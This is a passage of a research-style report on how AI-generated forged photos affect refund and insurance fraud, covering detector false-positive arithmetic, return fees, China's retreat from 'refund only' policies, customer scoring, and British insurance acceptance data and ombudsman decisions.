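The detector is equally accurate in both cases. But when only 2% of claims are false, it flags more honest claims than forgeries, even though it flags 5% of the honest claims and 90% of the forgeries. An employee who assumes that a flag means fraud would be wrong almost three times out of four. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1.8% for half the flags to be right.

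A 90% catch rate is also optimistic, since no system tested by Yu and colleagues or Tan and colleagues reached 70% overall. The next table applies measured rates to the same 10,000 claims, 2% of which are false. These rates come from test pictures, so the results are only a rough guide to real claims.

| Check | Forgeries caught, of 200 | Honest claims flagged, of 9,800 | Honest claims flagged per forgery caught |
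|---|---|---|---|
| Example detector | 180 | 490 | 2.7 |
| Best model, Yu and colleagues | 120 | 154 | 1.3 |
| Average visual detector, Yu and colleagues | 55 | 1,137 | 21 |
| Untrained people, Tan and colleagues | 131 | 3,508 | 27 |

The best model catches a third fewer forgeries than the example detector but flags less than a third as many honest customers, so a payer with mostly honest customers may well prefer it. Nearly 99% of Hive's flags on compressed pictures were right, but that would fall to about 61% if only 2% of claims were false, because Hive would catch 156 forgeries and flag about 100 honest claims.

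False positives also build up when a claim includes several pictures. GEICO asks drivers for ten. If each honest picture independently had a 5% chance of being flagged, 40% of honest drivers would have at least one flagged picture. The true figure would be lower, because ten photos from one phone tend to pass or fail together, but the rate per picture still understates the rate per customer.

### Honest claims made with AI

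All these calculations treat "made with AI" and "false" as the same thing. But an honest customer might use AI to brighten a dark photo of a dented door or remove a child's face from the background. Someone writing in a second language might ask a chatbot to draft the complaint. Most of the adults in Verisk's survey had used AI editing tools.

If 10% of honest claimants tidied up their photos with AI, a detector that caught every picture made or edited with AI and no others would flag 980 honest claims and 200 fraudulent ones. Only 17% of its flags would point to fraud, a lower share than the flawed detector achieved in the first example.

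Researchers do not agree on what a detector should flag. Yu and colleagues told the general-purpose models to flag AI enhancement as well as generation and editing. Von Stryk and Keuper counted any camera picture of a physical scene as real, however much the phone had processed it. Flagging the same photo of a dented door could be correct under the first rule and a false positive under the second.

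Retouching can also make detectors built to find outright fakes flag more real pictures. In *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (2026), one detector wrongly flagged 21.7% of real face pictures before retouching and 35.0% after heavy brightening. The test covered only faces, so the effect may differ for pictures of broken goods.

Detectors for text have a similar problem. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran two detectors on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed, so essentially every flag was a mistake. Both detectors rarely labelled a whole essay as AI-written. But when the researchers also counted essays labelled "mixed" and accepted less confident verdicts, GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold. A "mixed" label is correct for a complaint that a customer wrote and a chatbot polished, but it doesn't show whether the complaint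 is true.

### What happens after a flag

SAS's *Insurers grapple with new fraud threat* describes a screening system that the software company built for an insurer facing a surge in fraudulent receipts. The system produces a risk score that can lead to automatic approval, human review, or rejection, and it highlights suspicious areas of a picture for investigators. SAS doesn't report what share of fraud the system catches or how often it flags honest claims. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Images Used in E-Commerce Refund Fraud in China* reports that Chinese authorities have also launched tools to detect fake refund pictures.

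The harm from a given score depends heavily on what the payer does with it. Suppose the 670 claims flagged at a 2% false share are for $40 each. The payer could refuse them all, ask each claimant a second question, or ask for the items back.

We assume that a second question, such as a request for a short video, takes five minutes of staff time, or $2.50, and that nine in ten honest claimants and three in ten forgers answer it satisfactorily. When the payer asks for the item back, we assume that eight in ten honest claimants still have it and return it, which costs the payer $15 per return, and that forgers drop the claim.

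| Response to a flag | Honest claimants refused | Forged claims stopped | Cost of the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 490 | 180 | None |
| Ask a second question | 49 | 126 | $1,675 |
| Ask for the item back | 98 | 180 | $5,880 |

Asking a question instead of refusing the claim spares 441 honest people from refusal but pays 54 more forgers. Asking for the item back catches as many forgeries as refusal does, and most of the honest customers it refuses had thrown away something broken. The payer could avoid refusing them too by paying claims from customers with a clean record.

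In the short run, however, refusal earns the payer the most, because it avoids $7,200 in forged claims and keeps $19,600 owed to honest customers. Asking a question saves about $5,300 after costs, including $1,960 that honest people should have received. The question becomes the better choice once each wrongly refused customer costs the payer about $49 in lost future profit. A shop with loyal customers may lose that much, while an insurer whose customers rarely switch might not.

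These figures don't account for what forgers learn. If three in ten get past the question, more may try, and the payer may have to ask for returns more often. A payer could also have an employee look at each flagged picture first, which makes some sense because people and software make mistakes on different pictures. If the employee did as well as Tan and colleagues' volunteers, and made errors independently of the detector, this would clear about 315 of the 490 honest claimants but also let through 62 of the 180 forgeries.

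Some platform workers told Zhang and colleagues that they review automated flags by hand before contacting customers. Another worker called the "suspected AI" label a stalling tactic, because staff had no way to verify it and no guidance on what to do next. In that situation, a flag delays payment of honest and false claims alike without helping staff tell them apart.

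## How retailers and platforms responded, and what honest customers pay

A retailer or platform that suspects more forgery can tighten the rules for everyone or only for customers and claims that look risky. Blanket measures include return fees, shorter return periods, requiring customers to send items back and asking for more proof. Targeted measures include scoring customers by their account history, sending warnings and running extra checks on flagged claims. Blanket measures put a small burden on every honest customer. Targeted measures don't affect most of them, but the few who are wrongly flagged may lose their refund or their account.

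### Return fees

In the 2025 survey by NRF and Happy Returns, 72% of large American merchants charged for at least one way of returning an online purchase, up from 66% in 2024. NRF says in one place that these merchants started charging within the past 12 months, and in another that they charge now. The second reading is more plausible, because 72% could hardly have started in 2025 if 66% had already started the year before.

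A merchant that charges for one return method may keep another free. About half of merchants (51%) said fees had led shoppers to choose a free method instead. The share of merchants that let customers return online purchases to a shop also rose from 33% to 43%, and the share that accepted returns without a box or label rose from 17% to 25%. Customers who live near a shop or drop-off point can therefore often avoid the fee by making a trip, while others pay it.

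Honest customers pay most of the return fees. If 9% of returns are fraudulent, an $8 fee on 100 returns collects $728 from honest customers and $72 from dishonest ones. If the fee applied to every return, a Gen Z shopper with 7.7 returns a year would pay about $62, and a baby boomer with 4.8 would pay about $38.

In 2025, 57% of shoppers said they had at some point decided not to shop with a retailer after it started charging for returns, up from 40% in 2024. Shoppers may have come to dislike these fees more, but the question asked whether they had *ever* done this, so the share tends to rise as fees spread even if tolerance stays the same. Merchants noticed smaller effects, with 37% reporting that they had lost customers over fees and 24% that sales had fallen. Some may have replaced the customers they lost with shoppers who left other retailers over fees.

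Some customers learn about the return fee only after they have paid for the goods. The consumer advocate Elliott (2026) complains in *This holiday season, let's stop hiding the return policy* that too many American stores reveal their return rules too late. In NRF's survey, 81% of shoppers said they check the return policy when they first buy from an online retailer, but that doesn't help if the retailer changes the policy later.

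### How much of the tightening is about fraud

NRF asked merchants that charge for returns to rank their reasons. The table gives the share that put each reason first or second.

| Reason for charging | Ranked first or second |
|---|---|
| Higher cost of processing returns | 40% |
| Higher shipping prices | 40% |
| Economic uncertainty and tariffs | 33% |
| Discouraging returns | 31% |
| Reducing return fraud | 29% |
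| Shoppers' greater tolerance of fees | 27% |

Each merchant has two top reasons for charging for returns, so the shares for the six reasons add up to 200%. If merchants had ranked the reasons at random, each reason would have scored about 33%, but fraud scored less than that. Since 72% of merchants charge for returns, roughly one in five large merchants both charges and counts fraud among its two main reasons.

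This may understate the role of fraud, because the cost of processing returns includes opening parcels to look for decoys. Merchants may also prefer to blame courier prices rather than their customers. Even so, most of these fees would probably exist without image generators. *NRF finds shoplifting stabilizing as online fraud grows* (Howland, 2026) reports that loss-prevention specialists at more than 60 major retailers named phone scams, gift card scams and cargo theft among their top concerns, which suggests that forged refund claims are not retailers' biggest worry.

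Return fees are also a poor defence against forged pictures. A customer who gets a refund without returning the item pays no return fee. Sellers often have to pay the return postage when an item arrives damaged, as eBay requires, so fees usually apply to customers who say an item doesn't fit rather than those who say it arrived torn.

That difference gives customers a new reason to lie, so a blanket fee can create small false claims. Suppose a shop charges $8 to return a shirt that doesn't fit but nothing to return a torn one. A customer who sends a forged picture of a tear saves $8. In the earlier example, the smallest claim worth faking was about $26 when forging a picture cost $20, so forging one to avoid the $8 fee wasn't worthwhile. At 20 cents a picture, the threshold is about $5.50, and the forgery becomes profitable.

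Merchants' reports do not show whether return fees reduced fraud. Among merchants describing the results of their fees, 42% said return fraud had fallen and 44% said it had risen. If only the merchants that charge answered, about 258 of the 358 surveyed, the margin of error is around six percentage points, so the two-point gap could be due to chance. These figures are merchants' impressions, and NRF did not compare them with results at merchants that kept returns free. If fraud was rising everywhere, merchants could have seen it rise after introducing a fee even if the fee helped.

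Respondents' impressions differed widely in their other answers. Fifty-two percent said exchanges had increased, while 39% said they had decreased. The clearest reported benefit was fewer returns overall, reported by 53%, and the clearest drawback was more complaints, reported by 47%.

### Looser rules in the same year

NRF's merchants planned to loosen their rules at Christmas, even though they expected a surge in fraudulent returns then. This suggests that retailers had not come to distrust everyone.

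| Plan for managing holiday returns | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Require intact tags and receipts | 43% | 35% |
| Make holiday sale items final sale | 42% | 35% |
| Allow only exchanges on holiday sale items | 37% | 35% |
| Shorten the return period | 36% | 35% |
| Extend the return period | 36% | 37% |
| Hire seasonal staff to handle returns | 34% | 43% |

Requiring tags and receipts is the listed measure closest to asking for more proof, and it fell by eight points. Merchants planned to hire more people instead. Extra staff could also inspect returns more carefully, which would help catch decoys without asking more of honest customers.

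Amazon also made returns easier in early 2026. Under Amazon's *Prepaid return labels required for high-value items* (2026), independent American sellers who ship their own goods must use its prepaid return labels even for expensive items, which were previously exempt. In an earlier version of the notice, *Prepaid return labels required for high-value items starting February 8*, Amazon expected refunds to take seven days instead of 14 and said that buyers and sellers would no longer need to exchange messages. Sellers lose the chance to question a buyer before the return, but they get the item back.

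Retailers have good commercial reasons to stay lenient. Janakiraman, Syrdal and Freling combined the results of 21 earlier papers in *The Effect of Return Policy Leniency on Consumer Purchase and Return Decisions* (2016). They separated five ways in which a policy can be generous:

- time, such as 60 days instead of 30
- money, such as a full refund instead of one minus a fee
- effort, such as not requiring a receipt or the original tags
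- scope, such as accepting sale items
- exchange, such as paying cash instead of store credit

Overall, lenient return policies increased purchases more than they increased returns. Refunding more of the price and requiring less effort from customers increased purchases. Accepting a wider range of items increased returns, while longer return periods and cash refunds reduced them. Longer periods may reduce returns because customers with a close deadline decide before they have grown used to the item.

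On these results, fees and demands for proof are expensive ways to tighten a policy because they put off buyers, and shortening the return period may even backfire. Refusing returns of sale items is the restriction most likely to cut returns, but fewer merchants planned it in 2025 than in 2024. The meta-analysis covers all kinds of returns, most of them honest, and predates image generators, so it can't show how much fraud a lenient policy attracts. But it shows that stricter policies reduce sales, which may be why so many of NRF's merchants put money into staff.

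### China's retreat from "refund only"

Chinese platforms had gone much further in trusting buyers. According to KrASIA, Pinduoduo introduced a limited refund-only policy in 2021 and extended it to many more orders. Merchants said the platform monitored their conversations with buyers and refunded a buyer at once if it judged the seller's replies impolite. TechNode (2025) reports that the refund-only policy began with perishable goods and had become normal across all product categories by 2023.

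"Refund only" was originally meant to save merchants money on cheap and perishable goods that were not worth sending back, according to *啄木鸟消费观察｜“仅退款”换马甲*, an investigation for China National Radio (路 and 隋, 2026). As platforms competed for shoppers, the decision to waive a return moved from the merchant to the platform. Merchants then lost both the goods and the money on sales they would have disputed.

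Platforms began to retreat from refund-only policies before any law required it. Yicai Global's *Alibaba's B2B Marketplace 1688 to Scrap 'Refund Only' Policy* reports that from July 2024 Taobao stopped intervening in refund-only requests at shops with a customer experience score of at least 4.8. Kuaishou, a short-video platform with its own shops, ended its refund-only service that December. In January 2025 Pinduoduo stopped actively intervening for its top merchants. Taobao and Pinduoduo continued to overrule merchants with weaker reputations.

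Regulators then pressed for a general end to refunds without returns. The market regulator and the commerce ministry directed Pinduoduo's owner, PDD, to fix the practice, Chen reported in the South China Morning Post. IADS's *Chinese e-commerce platforms to end refund-without-returns amid weak economy* gives July 2025 as the deadline for platforms to stop. In April 2025, Taobao, JD.com, Pinduoduo, Douyin and Kuaishou asked for comments on new after-sales rules and promised not to intervene unnecessarily, according to Caixin Global (2025). Fan (2025) wrote in *China's e-commerce giants revise consumer refund rules* that merchants would handle refund requests after delivery.

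Forged pictures seem to have played little part in this decision. IADS attributes the order to merchants' finances in a slowing economy, the government's campaign against excessive price competition, and merchants' protests at an office of Temu, PDD's overseas marketplace. Merchants did complain that buyers abused the policy, but buyers can do that without a picture, by complaining about a perfectly good shirt. Forgery may have strengthened the case for change later, as convincing fakes became easier to make.

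Since 1 February 2026, Article 27 of 国家市场监督管理总局's *网络交易平台规则监督管理办法* (2025), the Chinese market regulator's rules for online platforms, has forbidden platforms to use their rules to force merchants, openly or in disguise, to bear the cost of refunds that let customers keep the goods. Violations carry a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $7,000 to $70,000), or up to 2 million yuan in serious cases. A draft amendment to the e-commerce law, *中华人民共和国电子商务法（修正草案征求意见稿）* (2026), would raise that maximum to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and, in the gravest cases, let regulators fine a platform up to 5% of its previous year's turnover.

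### The same refund under a new name

Nine months after the ban took effect, 路 and 隋 went back to merchants who had suffered from "refund only". Several platforms had replaced the term with "refund first" or "refund without return", but some merchants said the procedure was almost the same. The platform pays the buyer with the merchant's money, and the merchant must then try to get the goods back.

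In late April 2026, almost three months into the ban, a buyer sent a durian seller surnamed Cheng a photograph of a durian with firm flesh on one side and black mould on the other. Cheng thought this was impossible after one day in refrigerated transport. His staff asked for a continuous video of both sides, but the buyer refused and insulted them. The platform refunded the buyer at about 10:50 that morning. Cheng appealed with a video of the durian being packed, and by about 11:30 the platform had rejected the appeal.

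The order was worth 190.71 yuan (about $27). Cheng travelled 1,600 kilometres to the delivery address, which was a parcel collection point where the buyer had used a false name. He hired a lawyer, searched nearby villages and found his packaging, without the fruit, in a bin outside the buyer's house. On a second trip he brought the police a written complaint, and the buyer admitted forging the picture. Police detained her for seven days. Her father paid Cheng 1,000 yuan, which Cheng gave to charity, and the platform reimbursed the 190.71 yuan. Cheng had spent more than 5,000 yuan (about $700), or 26 times the price of the order.

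When Cheng asked why the platform had believed the picture, it explained that the buyer's account was new and had no record of malicious refunds. This check treats a lack of history as a reason for trust. A clean record is good evidence of honesty after ten years of purchases but almost none after a single order, so a forger who discards each account after use will always pass this check.

The platform also told 路 and 隋 that it screens evidence by software and by hand, and that merchants can appeal within 30 days. Cheng saw no sign of the manual check. He estimated that refund-only cases still made up 3% to 4% of his monthly orders, about the same as before the ban. One fruit seller's estimate is weak evidence, and it includes buyers whose durians really were rotten, but it matches what other merchants said about the new names.

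Platforms have also applied "refund first" to more expensive goods. A merchant in Shandong province sold two freezers for 4,070 yuan (about $580), and the platform refunded the buyer, who complained that they did not get cold enough. The merchant travelled to the buyer's home and found a freezer plugged in and running normally. In Hunan, a buyer ordered a Bluetooth speaker and returned a packet of cotton swabs. The parcel station's system marked the return as received, which triggered an instant refund, and the merchant had not filmed the unpacking. That refund required a return, so compulsory returns protect merchants only if somebody opens the parcel before the buyer is refunded.

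Chen Yinjiang, of a consumer-law research association in the China Law Society, told 路 and 隋 that a platform which refunds without strict review and leaves the merchant to chase the buyer is covertly coercing the merchant, which the rules forbid. If regulators agree, renaming the practice will not protect the platforms. Chen still defended quick refunds, since most buyers are honest and benefit from them. He proposed that platforms vary their checks by the type and price of the goods and have a human review claims from frequent claimants.

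路 and 隋 interviewed merchants, who are not well placed to notice when honest buyers lose out. If platforms do step back as the rules intend, a buyer whose fruit arrives rotten will have to convince a seller who loses money by giving a refund. The buyer's protection would then depend on appeals and on the seller's fear of bad reviews. Chinese law already lets online shoppers return most goods within seven days without giving a reason, but that right is of little use to someone whose fruit has spoiled. Shenzhen's market regulator (深圳市市场监督管理局), in its guidance *网络交易七日无理由退货合规指引*, tells sellers to mark exempt goods clearly and have the buyer tick a box before ordering.

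### Scoring customers

In NRF's survey, more merchants used AI or machine learning to detect return fraud (85%) than charged for returns. These systems look for patterns such as overstated quantities, empty boxes and tampered labels. Forty-five percent of the merchants called them effective, and 40% reported mixed results.

In an interview with NRF, David Sobie of Happy Returns argued that retailers go wrong when they verify nothing, or when they add friction for everyone and lose loyal customers. He recommended immediate refunds for most shoppers and extra review for a small set of flagged returns before any money is paid. Sobie's company sells this service, but his advice is consistent with the principle that a check is worth its cost only where the chance of fraud is high enough.

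Scoring works best if a few people file most of the false claims. In the earlier example, 950 customers each file one false claim a year and 50 professionals each file 100, for a total of 5,950. If a marketplace closed every account on its third claim, the professionals could file only 150 between them, and the total would fall by 82%.

Honest customers sometimes file three claims too. Shoppers in NRF's survey made 30 to 35 online purchases a year. If an honest customer places 30 orders a year with one marketplace and 2% arrive damaged, the chance of at least three damaged orders is about 2.2%. Among 100,000 honest customers, the rule would close nearly 2,200 accounts to stop 50 professionals. If the marketplace waited until the tenth claim, false claims would still fall by 76%, and practically no honest customer would reach the limit. The calculation assumes that breakages are independent,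 but a customer whose parcels always travel with a careless courier could reach ten claims without lying.

路 and 隋 report that police in Xi'an detained a 29-year-old woman in November 2026 on suspicion of fraud against Hema, a Chinese grocery chain. She had ordered snacks worth a few tens of yuan more than 400 times over three years and paid for none of them. At that rate she would have reached a limit of ten refunds in about a month. The report does not mention forged pictures, but such a limit would have worked whether she used them or not.

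Limiting claims per account does not stop people with many accounts. With a limit of ten, a professional needs ten accounts to file 100 claims, and the Hengshan fruit fraudster, Tan, had 75 phones. Payers must therefore decide how to treat an account with no history. Wu Shenkuo, a law professor at Beijing Normal University whom Xiao interviewed, would let software handle ordinary small claims and send new accounts, frequent refunds and large orders to a human reviewer. Cheng's platform treated a new account as a reason to pay. Wu's system would make honest newcomers wait longer for a first refund, but the platform's approach pays a forger with a new phone number in minutes. Human review of first claims seems less harmful, as long as the reviewer decides the claim rather than just delaying it.

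American shops were scoring returns long before generative tools appeared. The best-known system is The Retail Equation, now part of Appriss Retail. A cashier scans the customer's identity document, the system compares the return with the customer's earlier ones, and the shop accepts it, issues a warning or refuses. Customers can ask the company for a copy of their record. In 2018 the Wall Street Journal described a Best Buy customer who returned three phone cases and learned that he could make no more returns there for a year. Someone who buys several cases to see which fits and returns the rest looks much like someone who abuses the policy in the data.

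Companies that score customers publish how many claims they block but seldom how often they block honest ones. Taobao said it had blocked more than 400,000 unreasonable refund-only requests a day during the first two months of its new approach, according to Yicai Global. If 1% of those requests were honest, Taobao wrongly refused more than 4,000 a day. The true share could be far lower or higher. When false claims are rare, even an accurate system can flag more honest customers than forgers, as the earlier calculation with 10,000 claims showed.

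### Warnings and appeals

A retailer loses less by wrongly warning an honest customer than by wrongly banning one. Appriss Retail reported in 2026 that 90% of the roughly 1,000 consumers it surveyed would buy again from a retailer after receiving a warning about their returns, and estimated that this would preserve $75 billion in revenue. The respondents were stating an intention, and those who have never received such a warning may not know how they would react, particularly if they had done nothing wrong. Appriss Retail also sells software for deciding whom to warn, so the $75 billion is best read as a sales argument.

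The figure still makes sense when compared with the response to fees. Only people whose returns look unusual get a warning, and they can keep shopping. Warnings should work best on customers who stretch the rules without realising it. Someone who forges pictures already knows it is wrong, and learns from the warning only that the shop is watching the account.

When a system flags honest customers by mistake, they need an explanation and someone to complain to. In the same survey, 80% wanted transparency about how AI decides on returns. Seventy-one percent trusted human staff more than AI to approve a return, and 10% trusted AI outright.

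Under Article 19 of China's 2026 rules, a platform that takes a measure against a buyer or merchant must state the facts and reasons and offer a convenient way to appeal. If software alone handled the appeal, the buyer or merchant can demand a human decision. Article 21 requires platforms to divide the burden of proof fairly, and a platform that lightens it for one side must act against people who exploit the lighter burden.

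A platform that unreasonably restricts the right to appeal can be fined between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, but the rules set no specific fine for failing to give reasons, provide a human reviewer or divide the burden of proof fairly. For those failures, regulators can summon a platform's managers and require changes. A large platform can save a few yuan of staff time on each of millions of disputes, so it has little financial reason to read appeals carefully. The platform in Cheng's case rejected the appeal within about 40 minutes.

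### Where everyone did become a suspect

The clearest case of blanket distrust is Hengshan, where sellers stopped sending durians and cherries to an entire county because of Tan's forged claims. This was sensible for each seller, who loses a small profit by refusing an order but a whole durian to a forged claim. But an address is weak evidence about an individual, particularly where many people collect parcels from one station, as Cheng's buyer did. The residents had filed no claim, so they had no refused refund to appeal. Song Jian, a Beijing judge quoted in 羊城晚报's *全县都网购不到榴莲、车厘子，商家拒绝发货* (2026), said that platforms should bring in human reviewers promptly for high-risk orders and not leave everything to an algorithm.

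Return-shipping insurance pays the postage when a Chinese online shopper sends something back. 海峡都市报's *商家关闭运费险有何影响？* (2025) reports that many merchants had dropped this cover because of high return rates and people who exploited it. In Jiangxi province, two suspects had invented large numbers of sales, insured the return postage and collected more than 1 million yuan (about $140,000) in eight months. Each postage payment is small, so the fraud relied on many claims, and it needed fictitious orders, not pictures of damage. Once merchants dropped the cover, honest shoppers had to pay to send back clothes that didn't fit. The newspaper suggested letting merchants switch off the insurance only for customers who return a lot.

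Merchants had reasons besides fraud to drop the cover. Platforms had sometimes made it compulsory, and in August 2025 a deputy head of the market regulator said officials had urged platforms to stop requiring it, according to gmt8press' *Deng Zhiyong, Director of the Market Supervision Administration* (2025).

"Blanket distrust" therefore describes Hengshan accurately and the insurance withdrawals fairly well, but it describes large retailers in general poorly. American merchants charged more customers for returns, mostly because returns had become expensive, but they asked for less proof at Christmas and directed their suspicion at scored accounts. Chinese platforms kept believing buyers even after the government told them to stop making merchants bear the cost. Small sellers are the most likely to distrust everyone, because they cannot see a buyer's history elsewhere and one false claim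 can cancel the profit on dozens of sales.

### The cost of believing everyone

Honest customers also pay through higher prices, even when sellers trust them. If Cheng loses both the fruit and the money on 3% to 4% of orders, he must raise prices by about 3.1% to 4.2% to keep the same revenue. On a durian that sells for 190.71 yuan, that is 6 to 8 yuan, or about a dollar. Some of that increase covers fruit that really was rotten, which customers would pay for even without fraud.

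If retailers pass on all of the $14 billion in return fraud that Appriss Retail estimates, it adds roughly $40 a year for each person in the United States. That figure covers every kind of return fraud, and the share involving forged pictures is unknown. A shopper who pays an $8 return fee five times a year already spends as much on fees.

Who bears the loss also affects how carefully anyone checks claims. According to Google's *Updates to refund protection and chargeback cost responsibility* (2026), later in 2026 the company's app store and its developers will begin sharing the cost of chargebacks, which are payments that users dispute directly with their banks. Google has also promised stronger checks against refund abuse. Developers can't run those checks themselves, so they will depend on Google to look for false claims, even though Google will bear only part of the cost of those claims.

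## How insurers responded, and what honest claimants pay

Insurers came to trust photographs for much the same reasons as retailers, but they have less freedom to stop relying on them. A shop can refuse the next order from a customer it suspects, whereas an insurer has already taken the premium and must decide the claim. Most insurers have responded by adding checks to claims they used to pay almost automatically.

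### Checks on the fast track

Many insurers run a fast track for simple claims. Software confirms that the policy was in force and covers the loss, and that the amount is below a limit, then pays without anyone reading the file. Anything unusual goes to a claims handler. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a law firm's briefing, compares paying for damage based on pictures to banks accepting images of cheques and employers reimbursing photographed receipts. Models such as Google's Gemini 3 can now fabricate all of these images.

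Some insurers screen evidence as soon as the customer files a claim. Verisk's *Fraud in the age of gen AI* describes software that looks for wholly AI-generated pictures and flags people with no insurance history, who may be using a false identity. This flag can also catch honest customers, such as an 18-year-old insuring a first car. By contrast, the Chinese platform that refunded the durian buyer treated a new account as a reason to pay.

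British insurers were sharing fraud records before image generators existed. They set up a common register of fraudsters in 2012, the same year that a specialist police unit was created, according to Rainey and Walsh's *Remedies for fraudulent claims under the Insurance Act 2015*. Sharing records helps insurers detect reused evidence. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6215321*, the insurer ERGO refused several claims partly because it thought the customer had already used the photographs in claims with a previous insurer.

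Insurers can also ask for more documents, but this now burdens honest claimants more than forgers. Someone whose television really broke may spend an hour looking for the receipt, while a forger can fake one in a minute. A better check is to contact someone the claimant doesn't control, such as the garage or builder named on the invoice.

Human review slows a fast-track claim the most, because the file has to wait for a person.

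### What insurers have done and what they expect

Verisk's *State of Insurance Fraud Study* (2026) includes a survey of 300 American claims professionals at manager level or above. All said their company had acted against doctored or generated media in the past year, most often by training staff (54%) or writing new guidance for adjusters (51%). Fewer had built or bought detection technology (47%) or changed how they review claims (45%). Only these last two are likely to affect customers directly.

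Forty-four percent of insurers relied on manual review, and half of those required it for every submission. By these figures, about one insurer in five has a person look at all photos and documents. Sixty-five percent used AI detection tools from outside vendors, and 58% used general consumer tools for spotting AI images.

Of the respondents, 58% were very confident that they could detect edits to real pictures or videos, but only 32% said the same of deepfakes. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, however, the best retrained detector did far better on wholly generated images than on edited photos. Perhaps the respondents were thinking of clumsy Photoshop work, or of edits that also left a contradiction elsewhere in the file. If they were thinking of current editing tools, many are probably overconfident. About a third (35%) complained that their tools produced too many false positives.

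Verisk also asked what consequences insurers expected from this kind of fraud over the next three to five years.

| Expected consequence | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Stricter documentation or proof of loss for claimants | 45% |
| Longer handling times | 35% |
| Higher premiums | 35% |
| More disputes and refused claims | 26% |

These are forecasts, and Verisk sells detection tools. Many managers expect honest customers to wait longer and provide more proof, but the forecasts don't show that this has happened. JD Power's 2026 survey of American homeowners found that repair times had improved, though builders and the weather probably affect repair times more than fraud checks do.

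Policyholders worry about false positives too. In Verisk's consumer survey, 36% said one of their top concerns was having a legitimate claim denied because it was mistakenly flagged. The only concern more respondents named was higher premiums for honest customers (42%).

### Refusals and complaints in Britain

Acceptance rates should have fallen if insurers were refusing many more honest claims for fear of forgery. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) publishes these rates each year. In 2025 insurers accepted 99% of motor claims, 83–86% of travel claims and 62–71% of home claims.

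The motor figure is the most informative. I Love Claims' *Value Divide Persists as FCA Data Reveals Mixed Picture for Insurance Products* (2025) gives the same 99% acceptance rate for 2024. If a screening tool had led insurers to refuse one more honest motor claim in every 50, the rate would have dropped to about 97%. An increase of one in 500 could be hidden by rounding. The acceptance rate also probably misses claims that insurers accept but underpay, and claims that customers abandon after repeated requests for documents.

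Home insurance looks worse, but its figures are harder to interpret. I Love Claims reports that the acceptance rate fell to 71% in 2024, the top of the FCA's range for 2025. That range seems to cover several types of home policy, so comparing it with a single figure from the year before doesn't show that the rate fell again. The FCA's *General insurance value measures data 2024* warns that insurers may record refusals differently, with acceptance rates ranging from 50–55% at some firms to 95–100% at others. It also found no material change in acceptance or complaint rates between 2023 and 2024, the first full year after generative editing reached Photoshop.

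Complaints in 2025 equalled 7–13% of home claims and 5–6% of travel claims, compared with 0–6% for most other products. The FCA sees this as a continuing problem with how insurers handle home and travel claims, and the consumer group Which? had already made a formal complaint about both markets. The summary does not include the number of complaints that followed an accusation of fraud.

The same data offer a rare look at small claims, including false ones that nobody caught. Gadget insurance covers things like phones and laptops, so extra small forged claims ought to show up there. In 2025 the number of gadget claims fell by 8% while the number of policies fell by 5%, to 7.5 million, so claims per policy fell by about 3%. False claims could still have risen if honest customers claimed less, for example because their excess went up, but a large rise in forged claims would be hard to reconcile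 with these numbers.

In travel insurance, by contrast, payouts rose by 47% and premiums by 12%. The increases fit the jump in detected false travel claims in the insurers' own figures, but they could also reflect more cancellations or higher medical bills. The FCA does not give a cause.

### Honest documents that looked false

The Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between British consumers and financial firms. An investigator gives an opinion, and if either side rejects it, an ombudsman decides. The service rules on whether the insurer treated the customer fairly when it applied its fraud clause, not on whether the customer committed fraud.

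The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5955441*, decided in 2026, concerns a leak that damaged Miss H's apartment. Her builder's quotes didn't display properly, so she retyped them in a Word document. The insurer, Protector, paid for the floor but rejected the rest of the claim as fraudulent. Her version listed the same work and prices as the originals, and she had supplied screenshots of her messages and the builder's contact details. The investigator found no sign that Protector had contacted the builder. The ombudsman told Protector to reconsider the claim, pay Miss H £500 for the distress and remove any fraud markers against her name.

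A fraud marker can do a claimant more harm than the refused claim. In *DRN-3332271*, a 2022 ombudsman decision, a couple learned that they had a marker only when a lender turned down their mortgage application. They had claimed for a stolen laptop, and the dates stored in two photos suggested that the photos were taken after the theft. The ombudsman accepted that this justified further questions but decided that two photos' metadata was too little evidence for a finding of fraud. A wrong phone setting can produce a wrong date, and some people find that dates change when they download pictures from online storage. The insurer had to remove the marker and pay £300.

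Metadata is stronger evidence when other details agree with it. Insurance News describes a driver who bought cover at 9.15am and supplied crash photos stamped 9.38 and 9.40. The other driver's photos were stamped 8.41 and 8.53, and the same silver car appeared in the background of both sets. The Australian ombudsman concluded that the claimant had probably changed the times.

In *DRN-5724096* (2025), a British ombudsman found it reasonable for an insurer to apply its fraud clause and seek back the whole £8,003 it had paid Miss A for her car. The payment was the car's market value minus the excess. Miss A had said the car cost £8,995 and sent a handwritten invoice on which the total appeared to have been changed. The garage said by telephone that she had paid £7,650, and her bank records nearly matched that figure. Miss A denied altering the invoice and said she had paid the rest in cash.

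As far as the decisions show, none of the disputed evidence in these four cases came from an image generator. The cases also can't show how often insurers wrongly accuse people, because most customers with a refused claim never reach an ombudsman, and a claim refused in mid-2026 may not have led to a decision yet. So neither the regulator's figures nor these disputes yet link any rise in refusals to forged evidence.

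Evidence of delay is thinner still, and British law leaves room for it. The *Insurance Act 2015* requires insurers to pay within a reasonable time, which includes time to investigate. An insurer with reasonable grounds for disputing a claim doesn't break that rule merely by withholding payment during the dispute. As forgery gets easier, insurers may be able to show such grounds more easily. But the Act also takes into account the size and complexity of the claim, which should leave less room for delay on small, simple claims, such as one for a cracked phone. In Australia, Insurance News' *AFCA lets insurer put brake on claim, but overturns fraud finding* reports that the ombudsman found a fraud allegation over a damaged Audi unproven but still let the insurer pause the claim until the customer supplied more information.

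### A true loss with a false document

Under the *Insurance Act 2015*, an insurer doesn't have to pay a fraudulent claim, can recover anything it has already paid on it, and can treat the policy as having ended at the time of the fraud. According to its explanatory notes, the Act doesn't define a fraudulent claim and leaves that to the courts. English courts have long included genuine claims that have been dishonestly exaggerated.

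*DRN-4834764* (2024) shows how harsh this can be. A leak really had damaged a rented property, and the repair cost £7,183. The managing agent sent the insurer an invoice for £9,080, typed on an imitation of the repairer's headed paper, then persuaded the repairer to write a matching one. The ombudsman let the insurer reject the whole claim, although the landlord hadn't made the fake invoice.

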